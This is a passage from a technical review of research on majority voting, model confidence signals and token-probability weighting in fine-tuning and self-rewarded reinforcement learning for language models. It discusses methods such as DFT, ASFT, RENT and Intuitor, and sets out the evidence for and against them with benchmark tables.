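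Bahuguna's figures therefore approximate the number of questions on which the model sometimes answers correctly but more often gives a particular wrong answer. Majority-vote training would do harm on these questions.

However, the figures are imperfect evidence about reasoning. Llama's single-answer accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its correct answers were probably luck. Even a better model can choose the right letter without a correct solution. A minority answer to a four-option question is weaker evidence of sound but unusual reasoning than one to an open-ended mathematics problem.

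Agreement was also a poor guide on these questions. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when fewer than half agreed. For Llama, accuracy was slightly lower with high agreement, at 28.6% compared with 30.4%. Llama's high-agreement group contained only 35 questions, but its results show no sign of the steep rise in accuracy with agreement that Yu and colleagues found in mathematics.

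### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Models that reason at length before answering are usually more accurate, but their errors may also be more alike. This is hard to test by comparing two different models, because they also differ in training data and size. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with and without long reasoning, using a Qwen3 setting that turns it on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi ran the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models both ways, along with four models from two other families. Under each of these eight model settings, Althoubi sampled eight solutions to each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. This gave 74,944 samples, half of them from the Qwen3 models.

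Althoubi's main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the answer a, the index for that problem is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose six samples are wrong, four of them giving one answer and two giving another. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 0.47. It would be 0 if all six answers differed and 1 if all six matched. Scattered errors rarely outvote a correct answer, while identical ones often do.

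The table gives the averages for the 8-billion-parameter model. The index counts only problems with at least two wrong samples.

| Benchmark | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Under half of samples correct, reasoning off | Under half of samples correct, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
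| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

The index rose on all five benchmarks, and for the larger model too. Part of the rise could come from a change in which problems are counted, since reasoning leaves fewer and harder failures. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model had at least two wrong samples on 117 problems without reasoning but on only 25 with it. On the 21 problems common to both, the index rose from 0.374 to 0.457, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Althoubi repeated this matched comparison wherever enough problems remained, and the index rose in all nine cases. The nine cases are not independent, because they come from two sets of weights, but their consistent direction is better evidence than any single figure.

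Althoubi also reports that reasoning cut the number of distinct answers on MATH-500 from 522 to 339. This adds little evidence that reasoning makes the model's errors less varied. At the accuracies in the paper, the model gave about 620 wrong samples with reasoning off and 170 with it on, so the number of distinct answers would have fallen even if the errors were just as varied.

The last two columns of the table show an opposite effect. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which under half of the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over both model sizes and all five benchmarks. Althoubi calls this share the "danger zone". It includes problems with no correct sample, which no vote among the samples could get right.

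The two effects roughly cancel in average accuracy. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one raised accuracy by 1.1 points in the four reasoning settings and 3.5 points in the other four. The reasoning models were already close to perfect, though, and voting achieved about a quarter of the remaining possible improvement in both groups.

When the correct answer appeared in some samples but fewer than half, voting usually missed it. Voting chose the correct answer on 9.8% of these problems for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. When most samples were correct, voting almost never chose a wrong answer.

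### Token probabilities as a guide

Confidence rewards use token probabilities rather than votes on final answers, and there is some good evidence that these probabilities also track correctness. Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose entropy reward raised accuracy on several benchmarks, measured the correlation between confidence and accuracy before any training. They compared ways of choosing which tokens to include in the confidence measure on three datasets, and most gave a positive correlation. It was strongest for the last few tokens of the response and much weaker for the opening part.

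The correlation was also low for the tokens that spell out the final answer, even though these come late. (The paper's introduction suggests the opposite, but its own comparison doesn't support that.) The correlation is probably low because the preceding text has already settled the choice by the time the model writes the option letter, so almost every answer looks certain. In a second set of samples from Qwen2.5-7B, Bahuguna compared the log-probability of the chosen letter with that of the next-best letter. Even among answers that disagreed with the vote, the median gap corresponded to odds of more than 700 million to one.

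Averaging entropy over the whole response causes a different problem, because the average measures how predictable the prose is and is almost unaffected by the model's certainty about its answer. The responses in Bahuguna's second set averaged 602 tokens, of which the answer letter is one. In a subsample, the average entropy was 0.2232 over all tokens and 0.2237 without the answer token.

How well a model's confidence identifies correct answers also depends on how confidence is measured. Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, sampled 64 solutions per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on fairly hard mathematics problems. The average log-probability per token did not clearly separate correct solutions from wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for responses that never reached an answer. Their alternative, self-certainty,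 separated correct solutions from wrong ones better. It measures how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens is from uniform, averaged over the response.

In one example, the more likely of two solutions is wrong. Both arrive at the equation x² − 12x + 16 = 0. The first wrongly factors it as (x − 4)(x − 4), which equals x² − 8x + 16. The second applies the quadratic formula correctly. The wrong solution has a slightly higher average token probability, with a perplexity of 1.18 against 1.21 (lower means more probable). The correct solution has the higher self-certainty, at 17.02 against 14.49.

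Even so, picking the single solution with the highest self-certainty was less accurate than a plain vote on mathematics datasets with definite answers. Kang and colleagues did better than both by ranking the solutions by self-certainty and giving higher-ranked ones more votes. In one example with six solutions, the answers from most to least self-certain were 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50, and the correct answer was 64. A plain vote picks 50. If the first solution gets six votes, the second five, and so on down to one, 64 wins with 5 + 4 = 9 votes, while 12.5 and 50 get 6 each.

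Althoubi's results are less encouraging. The paper tested seven ways of weighting votes, six using a single signal each and one using a fitted combination of all six. Each was compared with plain voting across eight model settings and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 comparisons. None showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five had p-values below 0.05, while chance alone could produce up to 14.

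Althoubi's result is not strong evidence that confidence is useless. The weighted vote gave the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, so it could help or hurt in only about 1,000 cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of those. With only eight samples, modest weights seldom change the winner. Kang and colleagues used up to 64 samples and a measure that Althoubi did not test, so the two results are compatible. In Wang and colleagues' earlier comparison, weighting by length-averaged probabilities left the votes almost unchanged, which fits Althoubi's finding.

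Althoubi also found that the relation changed sign in one case. The fitted combination gave each signal a coefficient, which was positive if higher values predicted a correct answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the coefficient on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. With reasoning on, then, a more probable answer was a sign of error. One possible reason is that a long chain of reasoning commits the model to an answer, so the final probability reflects the strength of that commitment.

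The reversal is in a coefficient that describes the effect of log-probability when the other five signals, including agreement among samples, stay the same. Log-probability on its own could still be higher for correct answers. The paper gives no uncertainty interval for the coefficients. The 32-billion-parameter model showed no reversal, as its coefficient was negative both with reasoning off (−0.080) and with it on (−0.379).

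### Why a good average can hide the minority cases

Studies often summarize a confidence measure by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A measure no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Agreement among samples does well by this standard, with Althoubi's figures for the Qwen3 models running from 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 and from 0.81 to 0.89 on the other benchmarks combined.

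But a high AUROC may only mean that the model is more confident on easy problems. Suppose a test has 80 easy problems, where 95% of samples are correct, and 20 hard ones, where 20% are correct. The model is more confident on every easy problem than on any hard one. Within each problem, though, it is equally confident in correct and wrong samples, so confidence can't help choose between them. The AUROC over all samples is still 0.875. Now suppose that on every hard problem the model is more confident in the wrong samples than in the correct ones. The AUROC falls only to 0.855, although a reward for confidence would now favor wrong answers on all 20 hard problems.

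Training methods that compare several solutions to one problem depend on how the model's confidence differs among those solutions. Prabhudesai and colleagues report only an overall correlation between accuracy and confidence, and easy problems could account for much of it. Their plots show confidence and accuracy rising together during training, but both can rise on average even if the model is more confident in wrong solutions to particular problems.

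Bahuguna used the same samples to compare correct and wrong answers across all questions and within individual questions. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct answers had a large gap between the chosen letter and the next-best one, compared with 76.2% of wrong answers, a difference of 5.9 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 9.9). Within questions that had both correct and wrong answers, the difference was −1.4 points (−5.0 to 2.2). The gap helped to identify easier questions, but the data don't show that it helped to identify the better answer to a given question.

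Other measures do help distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question. Bahuguna cites work by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which every signal passed a within-question test. Bahuguna also cites a study in which Iwase and colleagues cut solutions short and had the model write the rest again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the model reached its original answer again more often when that answer was correct. The reasoning may therefore contain useful information even if the final token no longer does.

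Answer format explains part of the disagreement between the studies. On an open-ended problem, wrong answers can scatter over many values, so a correct answer can win with a small share of the votes. A question with four options has only three wrong ones. Even if wrong answers spread evenly across those three, two wrong answers will match a third of the time, and GPQA's attractive wrong options raise that rate. This is partly why the collision index with reasoning off was 0.650 on GPQA and 0.141 on AIME.

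Guessing also limits how well any confidence measure can do on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi considers a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers. Since nothing in the output separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one, the AUROC can't exceed

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with 38.6% accuracy on GPQA, K (the share of questions it knows) is 0.18, and about 53% of its correct answers are lucky guesses. These guesses limit the highest possible AUROC to 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which is less poor relative to that limit than to 1.

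Difficulty matters within a single format too. Across the open-ended mathematics contests in Zhao and colleagues' study, the share of available correct answers that lost the vote ranged from 5% to 48%. Subject also seems to matter. On GPQA, voting hurt Qwen on 67% of chemistry questions, 50% of physics questions and 37% of biology questions, though only 19 questions were in biology. The same measure can also give opposite results on two sets of mathematics problems. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model in Althoubi's study, low entropy on the answer tokens was associated with correct answers on AIME (AUROC 0.803) but with wrong answers on MATH-500 (0.389).

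A developer who looks only at the average effect of a confidence reward is therefore likely to miss the harm on hard problems. In the example with 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones, only 5% of all correct samples come from the hard problems, so these problems barely affect the average. Correct solutions to them are already rare, and a reward that favors the wrong answer could eliminate them.

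## Experiments that weight example solutions by token probability

Fine-tuning on written solutions is a simple way to test the effect of weighting tokens by the model's own probabilities, because a developer can change the weights and keep everything else the same. The solutions may contain steps that the model would rarely write, and the weighting determines how much it learns from those steps.

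### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by p, the model's current probability for that token. This changes the loss from −log p to −p log p, with the multiplier held constant when computing the gradient.

The effect is clearest on the logit, the raw score a model gives a token before converting all the scores into probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning maximizes log p, where p is the target token's probability. Log p rises with the token's logit at a rate of 1 − p, so ordinary fine-tuning pushes the logit up with that strength. DFT multiplies this by p, which gives p(1 − p), the rate at which p itself rises with the logit. DFT therefore maximizes each target token's probability instead of its logarithm.

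| Probability of the target token | Push in ordinary fine-tuning, 1 − p | Push in DFT, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

With DFT, the model learns as little from a token it gives a 1% probability as from one it gives 99%. If there are only two possible tokens and the steps are small, raising the target token's probability from 1% to 50% takes about 19 times as many steps with DFT as with ordinary fine-tuning. Starting from 0.1%, it takes about 130 times as many.

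Wu and colleagues defend the change by rewriting ordinary fine-tuning as reinforcement learning. In this version, the model samples whole solutions and earns a reward only when a sample matches the example exactly. The reward must be 1/π to reproduce the ordinary gradient, where π is the model's probability for the example. The least probable examples therefore get very large rewards, and Wu and colleagues say this makes training unstable and leads to overfitting. DFT's multiplier cancels the 1/π, so every example earns a reward of 1.

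The instability is smaller than this argument implies. The model would sample the example only a fraction π of the time, so the small probability cancels the large reward on average, and the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to any logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The paper also gives a better argument, that improbable tokens are often poor targets. An example solution is one wording out of many, and training the model to copy it exactly may damage skills the model already has.

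The main experiment used 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a large collection of mathematics problems. The scores are average accuracies (%) on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
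| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

On the hard AIME 2024 contest, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the largest Qwen model's accuracy from 6.68% to 2.48%, while DFT raised it to 8.56%. DFT did better at all four learning rates that Wu and colleagues tried on the smaller Qwen model, so a badly chosen rate doesn't explain its advantage. When that model was trained on its own correct solutions, DFT reached an average of 35.43%, compared with 23.97% for equal weights.

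The weighting has to be done token by token. When Wu and colleagues weighted each solution by its path likelihood, the average was 15.75%, about the same as before training, because the product of so many probabilities is tiny and reduced the loss to almost zero. Weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities gave 17.21%.

These averages come from sampling at temperature 1, which draws each token with the probability the model gives it. A model that becomes more certain of its preferred tokens makes fewer random errors in such a test, even if it has learned no new mathematics, so some of DFT's gain could come from this sharpening.

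Wu and colleagues also report that DFT failed on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They explain that DFT tends to reinforce answers the model already considers likely, which doesn't help when the model hasn't learned the fact.

### Training on a shrinking part of the data

DFT recomputes its weights as the model changes, so a token that becomes more probable gets more weight, which can make it more probable still. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) object in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that this makes the model concentrate on "a diminishing subset of training data" and drift from its starting distribution.

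In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) observed this loop directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model with DFT on 10,000 medical questions and tracked the probabilities of tokens in 64 held-out examples, grouping the tokens by their probability before training. Probabilities in the highest groups quickly approached one, while those in the lowest groups moved toward zero. Ordinary fine-tuning had a similar but weaker effect.

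Each DFT update raises the probability of the target token at its own position, but some target tokens still become less likely because all positions share the network's parameters. Updates for other tokens can lower the probability of an improbable token, and DFT's own update for that token is too small to make up for this. Wu and colleagues saw a similar split on their mathematics data, where many tokens ended up with very high or very low probabilities. The lowest group consisted mostly of punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let", so a low token probability often reflects a choice of wording and has little to do with the reasoning.

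As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), which adds a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. They tested it with LLaMA-2-7B on medicine and code and with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. The table gives average scores (%).

| Subject and number of examples | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 10,000 | 31.38 | 33.37 | 29.19 | 42.03 |
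| Medicine, 100,000 | 31.38 | 35.71 | 38.06 | 39.98 |
| Mathematics, 10,000 | 12.61 | 16.73 | 27.77 | 28.75 |
| Mathematics, 100,000 | 12.61 | 19.15 | 26.04 | 30.50 |
| Code, 10,000 | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 | 27.0 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives DFT's score in the first row as 25.97, but both figures are below the score before training. DFT beat ordinary fine-tuning on medicine once there were 100,000 examples, so the subject alone doesn't determine whether DFT helps. The penalty alone doesn't explain ASFT's results, because adding it to ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 medical examples gave a score of 30.95, slightly below the score before training.

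Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that DFT optimizes a tighter lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective than ordinary fine-tuning. The proof compares one term of each bound and leaves out other terms that also differ. If the model already matches the distribution that produced the examples, the ordinary bound is exact, and no other bound can be tighter. The evidence for ASFT is therefore its test scores rather than this proof.

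The penalty mostly protects tokens that were likely under the original model. It pushes a token's logit back up with a strength equal to the penalty's weight, λ, times the probability the token has lost. These experiments use λ = 0.05, so the push on a token that began at 1% is at most 0.0005. Ordinary fine-tuning would push it with a strength of 0.99.

An outside comparison was less favorable to ASFT. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, compared it with DFT on six mathematics benchmarks. ASFT scored below DFT on five of the six with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but above it on five of the six with the 7-billion-parameter version. Their own method reduces the weight of only those tokens below a probability threshold.

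Wang, Salzmann and colleagues measured pass@16 to check coverage as well as average accuracy, again after training on 100,000 NuminaMath-CoT solutions. They included a version of DFT that takes its token weights from a frozen copy of the original model, so these weights stay fixed. The table gives averages (%) over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@16 | Qwen3-8B-Base, average | Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@16 |
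|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.95 | 64.12 | 29.87 | 66.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.54 | 55.52 | 23.22 | 55.03 |
| DFT | 35.89 | 53.86 | 36.36 | 57.41 |
| ASFT | 35.90 | 60.85 | 35.01 | 62.33 |
| DFT with frozen weights | 39.65 | 68.62 | 36.65 | 63.77 |

DFT raised the first model's average accuracy by 15 points but lowered its pass@16 by 10, which is the pattern narrowing would produce. However, ordinary fine-tuning lowered pass@16 almost as much on that model and more on the other, so self-likelihood weighting can't be the only cause of the drop. ASFT had about the same average accuracy as DFT but a clearly higher pass@16, which suggests the penalty's main benefit in mathematics is to preserve coverage.

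The frozen version also gives improbable tokens very little weight, yet it kept much more coverage than DFT. Recomputing the weights therefore seems to reduce coverage more than the low starting weights do. For a token that starts at probability 0.01, both methods push with strength 0.0099. If other updates lower that probability to 0.001, the DFT push falls to 0.001, while the frozen version still pushes with about 0.01. The mathematical analysis showed a similar difference between fixed rewards and rewards that change with the policy.

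The size of the difference is uncertain because the average weights every benchmark equally, so the 30 problems of AIME 2024 count as much as hundreds of problems elsewhere. On the first model, the frozen version beat DFT by an average of 14.8 points, and about 9.5 of those points came from AIME 2024 and another contest with 40 problems. The advantage on the three larger benchmarks was still 7 to 10 points.

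The lost coverage seems to matter for later training. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B-Base after each kind of fine-tuning. The model that began with ordinary fine-tuning rose to an average of 42.67%, passing the one that began with DFT, which reached 39.63%. Its pass@16 was also higher, at 70.24% against 59.40%.

Developers already use the weighting on much larger models. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Writer used ASFT, with a penalty weight of 0.1, to train a 744-billion-parameter model for tasks that involve software tools. The team ran both ordinary fine-tuning and ASFT during development but published no scores comparing them. The report therefore shows that the method is practical at this scale, but not whether it helped.

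### How much the base model already knows

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied when such weights help, using a family of losses that includes both ordinary fine-tuning and DFT. The loss for a token with probability p is (1 − p^α)/α, and the size of its gradient with respect to the token's logit is p^α(1 − p). As α approaches zero, the loss becomes that of ordinary fine-tuning, and α = 1 gives DFT. Larger values of α favor tokens that the model already gives high probability. With α = 10, the gradient is largest at a probability of about 0.91.

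The experiments compared three subjects that differ in how well the model predicts the example solutions before training. One subject is puzzles in which the model has to read a word drawn with text characters, a task its earlier training had hardly covered.

| Subject and model | Average token probability before training | Score with ordinary fine-tuning | Score with DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
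| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Word puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

DFT was much better than ordinary fine-tuning in mathematics and about equal in medicine. It was useless on the puzzles, where its answers were less similar to the right words than the untrained model's. In general instruction-following, ordinary fine-tuning won more of the comparisons when the model had 3 billion parameters, and DFT won more when it had 14 billion.

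The puzzle result follows from DFT's gradient, which is very small for tokens whose probability starts near zero. Li, Qiu and colleagues measured the average probability of the training tokens after training, which is the quantity DFT maximizes. In mathematics, DFT raised it from 0.80 to 0.87 and ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.83. On the puzzles, DFT did worse even on this measure, reaching only 0.32 while ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.65.

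They also trained a mathematics model on selected tokens only. Most of the harm from ordinary fine-tuning came from the least probable tenth of the tokens. Training on only the most probable tenth gave the best results for every loss they tried, well above ordinary fine-tuning on all tokens. The model could already predict those tokens almost perfectly, so it probably learned few new steps from them and instead became more consistent at producing solutions it already knew. That would explain a large gain in average accuracy.

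Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest checking the average token probability before choosing a loss. This is reasonable advice for a whole dataset, but the average is a poor guide to individual steps. A model that assigns the tokens in mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.81 still assigns some of them 0.01, and some of these unlikely tokens may carry the idea that solves the problem.

### Noise, or what the model lacks

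*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token in an example can be improbable for two reasons. The model may be unsure what comes next, and then the example may supply something it lacks. Or the model may confidently prefer a sensible alternative, and then the example's token may be an arbitrary choice of words or a mistake. In both cases, ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model strongly toward the token, while DFT does so only weakly.

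Entropy can help separate these cases, since it is high when the model is uncertain and low when it confidently predicts something other than the example's token. A method called EAFT gives more weight to high-entropy tokens, so the model still learns from the uncertain cases but less from the confident conflicts. In the comparison by Li, He and colleagues, EAFT helped little in mathematics. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its average accuracy was 22.73%, compared with 21.93% for ordinary fine-tuning and 37.52% for DFT. In code, with Qwen3-4B-Base, ordinary fine-tuning had the highest average of the three at 45.72%, compared with 42.13% for EAFT and 40.04% for DFT.

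Wang, Salzmann and colleagues had more success with a rule based on rank. For each target token, they add up the original model's probabilities for all tokens that are no more likely than the target, including the target itself. They keep the token at full weight if the sum is at least 0.5 and drop it otherwise. If a target has a probability of 0.10 but is the model's most likely token, the sum is 1 and the target gets full weight, whereas DFT would give it a weight of 0.10. On the two models in the pass@16 comparison, this rule raised average accuracy to 40.67% and 39.21%, and pass@16 was 69.60% and 65.58%.

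Neither rule solves the problem for correct but unusual reasoning. In the four-token example at the start, the correct continuation has probability 0.10 and the wrong one has 0.80. If the remaining 0.10 is spread over rarer tokens, the correct token's sum is 0.20, and the rank rule drops it. An entropy rule would also give it less weight, because the model is fairly sure of the wrong continuation. When the model confidently disagrees with an example token, the token may be noise or the model may be wrong. Telling these cases apart takes evidence beyond the model's own probabilities, such as a check of the final answer.

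Li, He and colleagues find a similar limit in their own method, which first fine-tunes the model normally and then adjusts the strength of the learned changes to reduce entropy. In a simplified case with one correct and one incorrect option, they show that reducing entropy strengthens helpful changes if the correct option is already more probable, but harmful ones if it is less probable.

### Losses that favor coverage

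Weighting can also be used to recover diversity. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) describe the choice of weighting in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under the true distribution of text, and recall is the share of that distribution the model covers. They show that three existing losses that favor likely text all promote precision. One of them, GOLD, multiplies each token's loss by the square root of its probability. A token with probability 0.01 therefore gets a weight of 0.1, which is ten times its weight in DFT and a tenth of its weight in ordinary training.

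Verine and colleagues show why sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the distribution, often fails to restore diversity after a model has been trained for precision. At most positions only a few tokens are acceptable, but the model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a higher temperature makes the unacceptable ones more likely.

Suppose the usual token has a probability of 97%, a correct but unusual one has 1%, and 50,000 unacceptable tokens share the remaining 2% equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 increases the unusual token's probability to 1.8%, but it also increases the combined probability of the unacceptable tokens to 19%. At a temperature of 2, their combined probability is 97%, and the unusual token's falls to 0.3%.

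Verine and colleagues therefore recommend training for recall first and lowering the temperature later if precision matters more. They modified the three losses to favor recall, which improved recall in most of their experiments. Their advice is nearly the opposite of what DFT does, but the two have different aims. A developer who wants one good answer can accept some lost coverage, but coverage matters more to one who plans to sample many solutions or continue with reinforcement learning.

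### Filtering a model's own correct solutions

There is also evidence that a model can learn better without some of its unusual correct solutions. In *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve* (2024, presented at AAAI 2025), Jiang, Chan and colleagues trained models on solutions the models had written themselves. Discarding solutions with wrong answers is standard, but they found that it also helped to discard some with correct answers, namely those far from a reference distribution, which was represented by a small set of trusted examples.

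This supports some filtering. A strange solution may have reached the right number by luck or through two errors that cancel, and training on it would teach the model those errors. Even a sound solution can be so oddly written that training on it does more harm than good.

Their weight differs from raw likelihood in two ways. It compares a solution's loss with the average loss on the trusted examples, so the standard comes partly from outside the model. It also counts distance both above and below that average. If the average is 0.5, solutions with losses of 1.0 and 0.25 are both off by a factor of two, so the method treats them as equally far away. A likelihood weight would favor the second solution because it is more probable.

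The filter still measures only how improbable the text is, so it can't distinguish an unusual proof that is sound from one that reached the right answer by luck. Its benefit shows that unusual solutions in such a collection are less useful on average than typical ones, but a few of the discarded solutions could be the most useful in the set.

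## Experiments that reward a model for its own confidence

Fine-tuning on solutions from an outside source can train a model on steps it would almost never take. Reinforcement learning on a self-assigned reward can't, because the model generates every solution it trains on and the reward comes from its own probabilities or votes.

Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several solutions to a problem and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes solutions with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. Because of the division, a tiny difference in reward can have as much effect as a large one. Based on the mathematical analysis, averaging log-probability over tokens was expected to greatly weaken sharpening,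 but GRPO's rescaling cancels most of that effect.

### Five rewards and their formulas

In the formulas below, L is the number of tokens in an output, p_t is the probability of the token at position t, π_t is the model's next-token distribution at that position, and H_t is the entropy of π_t. KL(U‖π_t) is the divergence of π_t from the uniform distribution U, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

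| Reward | Formula | Method that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Path probability | p_1 × p_2 × … × p_L | RLSC |
| Average log-probability | (1/L) × sum of log p_t | EM-RL |
| Negative token entropy | −(1/L) × sum of H_t | RENT, EM-RL |
| Self-certainty | (1/L) × sum of KL(U‖π_t) | Intuitor |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0 | Test-Time Reinforcement Learning |

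Li, Skripkin and colleagues developed RLSC, and Prabhudesai and colleagues developed RENT. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. Intuitor uses Kang and colleagues' self-certainty measure as a reward.

Entropy and self-certainty both measure confidence, but they can rank the same two distributions in opposite orders. Suppose that, with a vocabulary of four tokens, a model gives two tokens about 0.50 each and the other two 0.001 each at one position. At another position, it gives one token 0.90 and the other three about 0.033 each. The second distribution has lower entropy (0.43 against 0.71), but the first has higher self-certainty (2.42 against 1.19). This is because self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so it depends heavily on how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are. An entropy reward therefore penalizes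 a model for splitting its probability between two good continuations. Self-certainty can leave that split in place, but neither reward protects a correct step that the model considers very unlikely.

### The gains reported in 2025

Several groups reported large improvements within a few months of one another. The table shows accuracy (%) on MATH-500, a benchmark they all used. The last row is a comparison run that used true answers.

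| Reward | Model | Training problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path probability (RLSC) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 51.4 | 72.6 |
| Low entropy, one problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 | 53.0 | 78.8 |
| Negative entropy (RENT) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 itself | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 | 54.4 | 63.6 |
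| True answers | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 | 54.4 | 63.6 |

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues trained a model on a single problem. Instead of using reinforcement learning, they directly adjusted the model to lower the average entropy of its own samples. After only ten steps, accuracy over six benchmarks in mathematics, logic and code rose from 29.2% to 51.1%.

The problem asks for a wind speed. The dataset gives the answer as 12.8, although the correct value is about 12.7. The error could not affect the training, which never uses the answer. However, Gao and colleagues did need answers to choose the problem, because they looked for one that the model solved only some of the time. They also reported peak results, and changing only the random seed could change a run's average score by up to a factor of two. A developer without labeled test problems would have trouble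 picking out the good runs.

Path probability probably did not cause the RLSC gain. Li, Skripkin and colleagues trained for 10 or 20 steps, and their algorithm weights each solution by its path probability plus a small constant, such as 0.1. A solution of 500 tokens with probability 0.95 each has a path probability below one in a hundred billion, so its weight is almost exactly the constant. Nearly all solutions of realistic length therefore count equally, and equally weighted updates on a model's own samples should cancel out on average. Only very short outputs get noticeably more weight. For example, an output of 20 such tokens has a path probability of 0.36.

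Much of the gain in these experiments could instead come from better formatting. Li, Skripkin and colleagues write that the untrained model often failed to function properly in their evaluation. Before training, the smallest Intuitor model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 0.2% of grade-school word problems because it mostly produced repetitive nonsense. Afterward, it solved 71.1%. A reward for confidence is unlikely to have taught it arithmetic, so training must mostly have made it use what it already knew.

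Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this explanation with a control that rewarded models only for formatting their answers correctly. RENT beat the control in 25 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, which suggests that the effect goes beyond formatting. But on every benchmark except the grade-school one, they trained and tested the models on the same problems, though without labels. On the grade-school benchmark, RENT beat the control for only three of the six models, and five of the six differences were at most one percentage point.

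Another experiment compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaging scores over five benchmarks. The untrained model scored 50.2%. Random rewards and the format reward each raised this to 52.8%, while self-certainty reached 55.5%, majority voting 55.9% and RENT 57.7%. RENT's lead over majority voting comes entirely from AIME, which has 30 problems, and the two were about equal on the other four benchmarks.

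Gao and colleagues conclude that entropy minimization shapes the distribution a model already has and teaches it nothing new. Their results on other models fit this explanation. The same procedure raised Llama-3.1-8B's average only from 32.0% to 33.1%, and it lowered the average from 49.3% to 44.5% for a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

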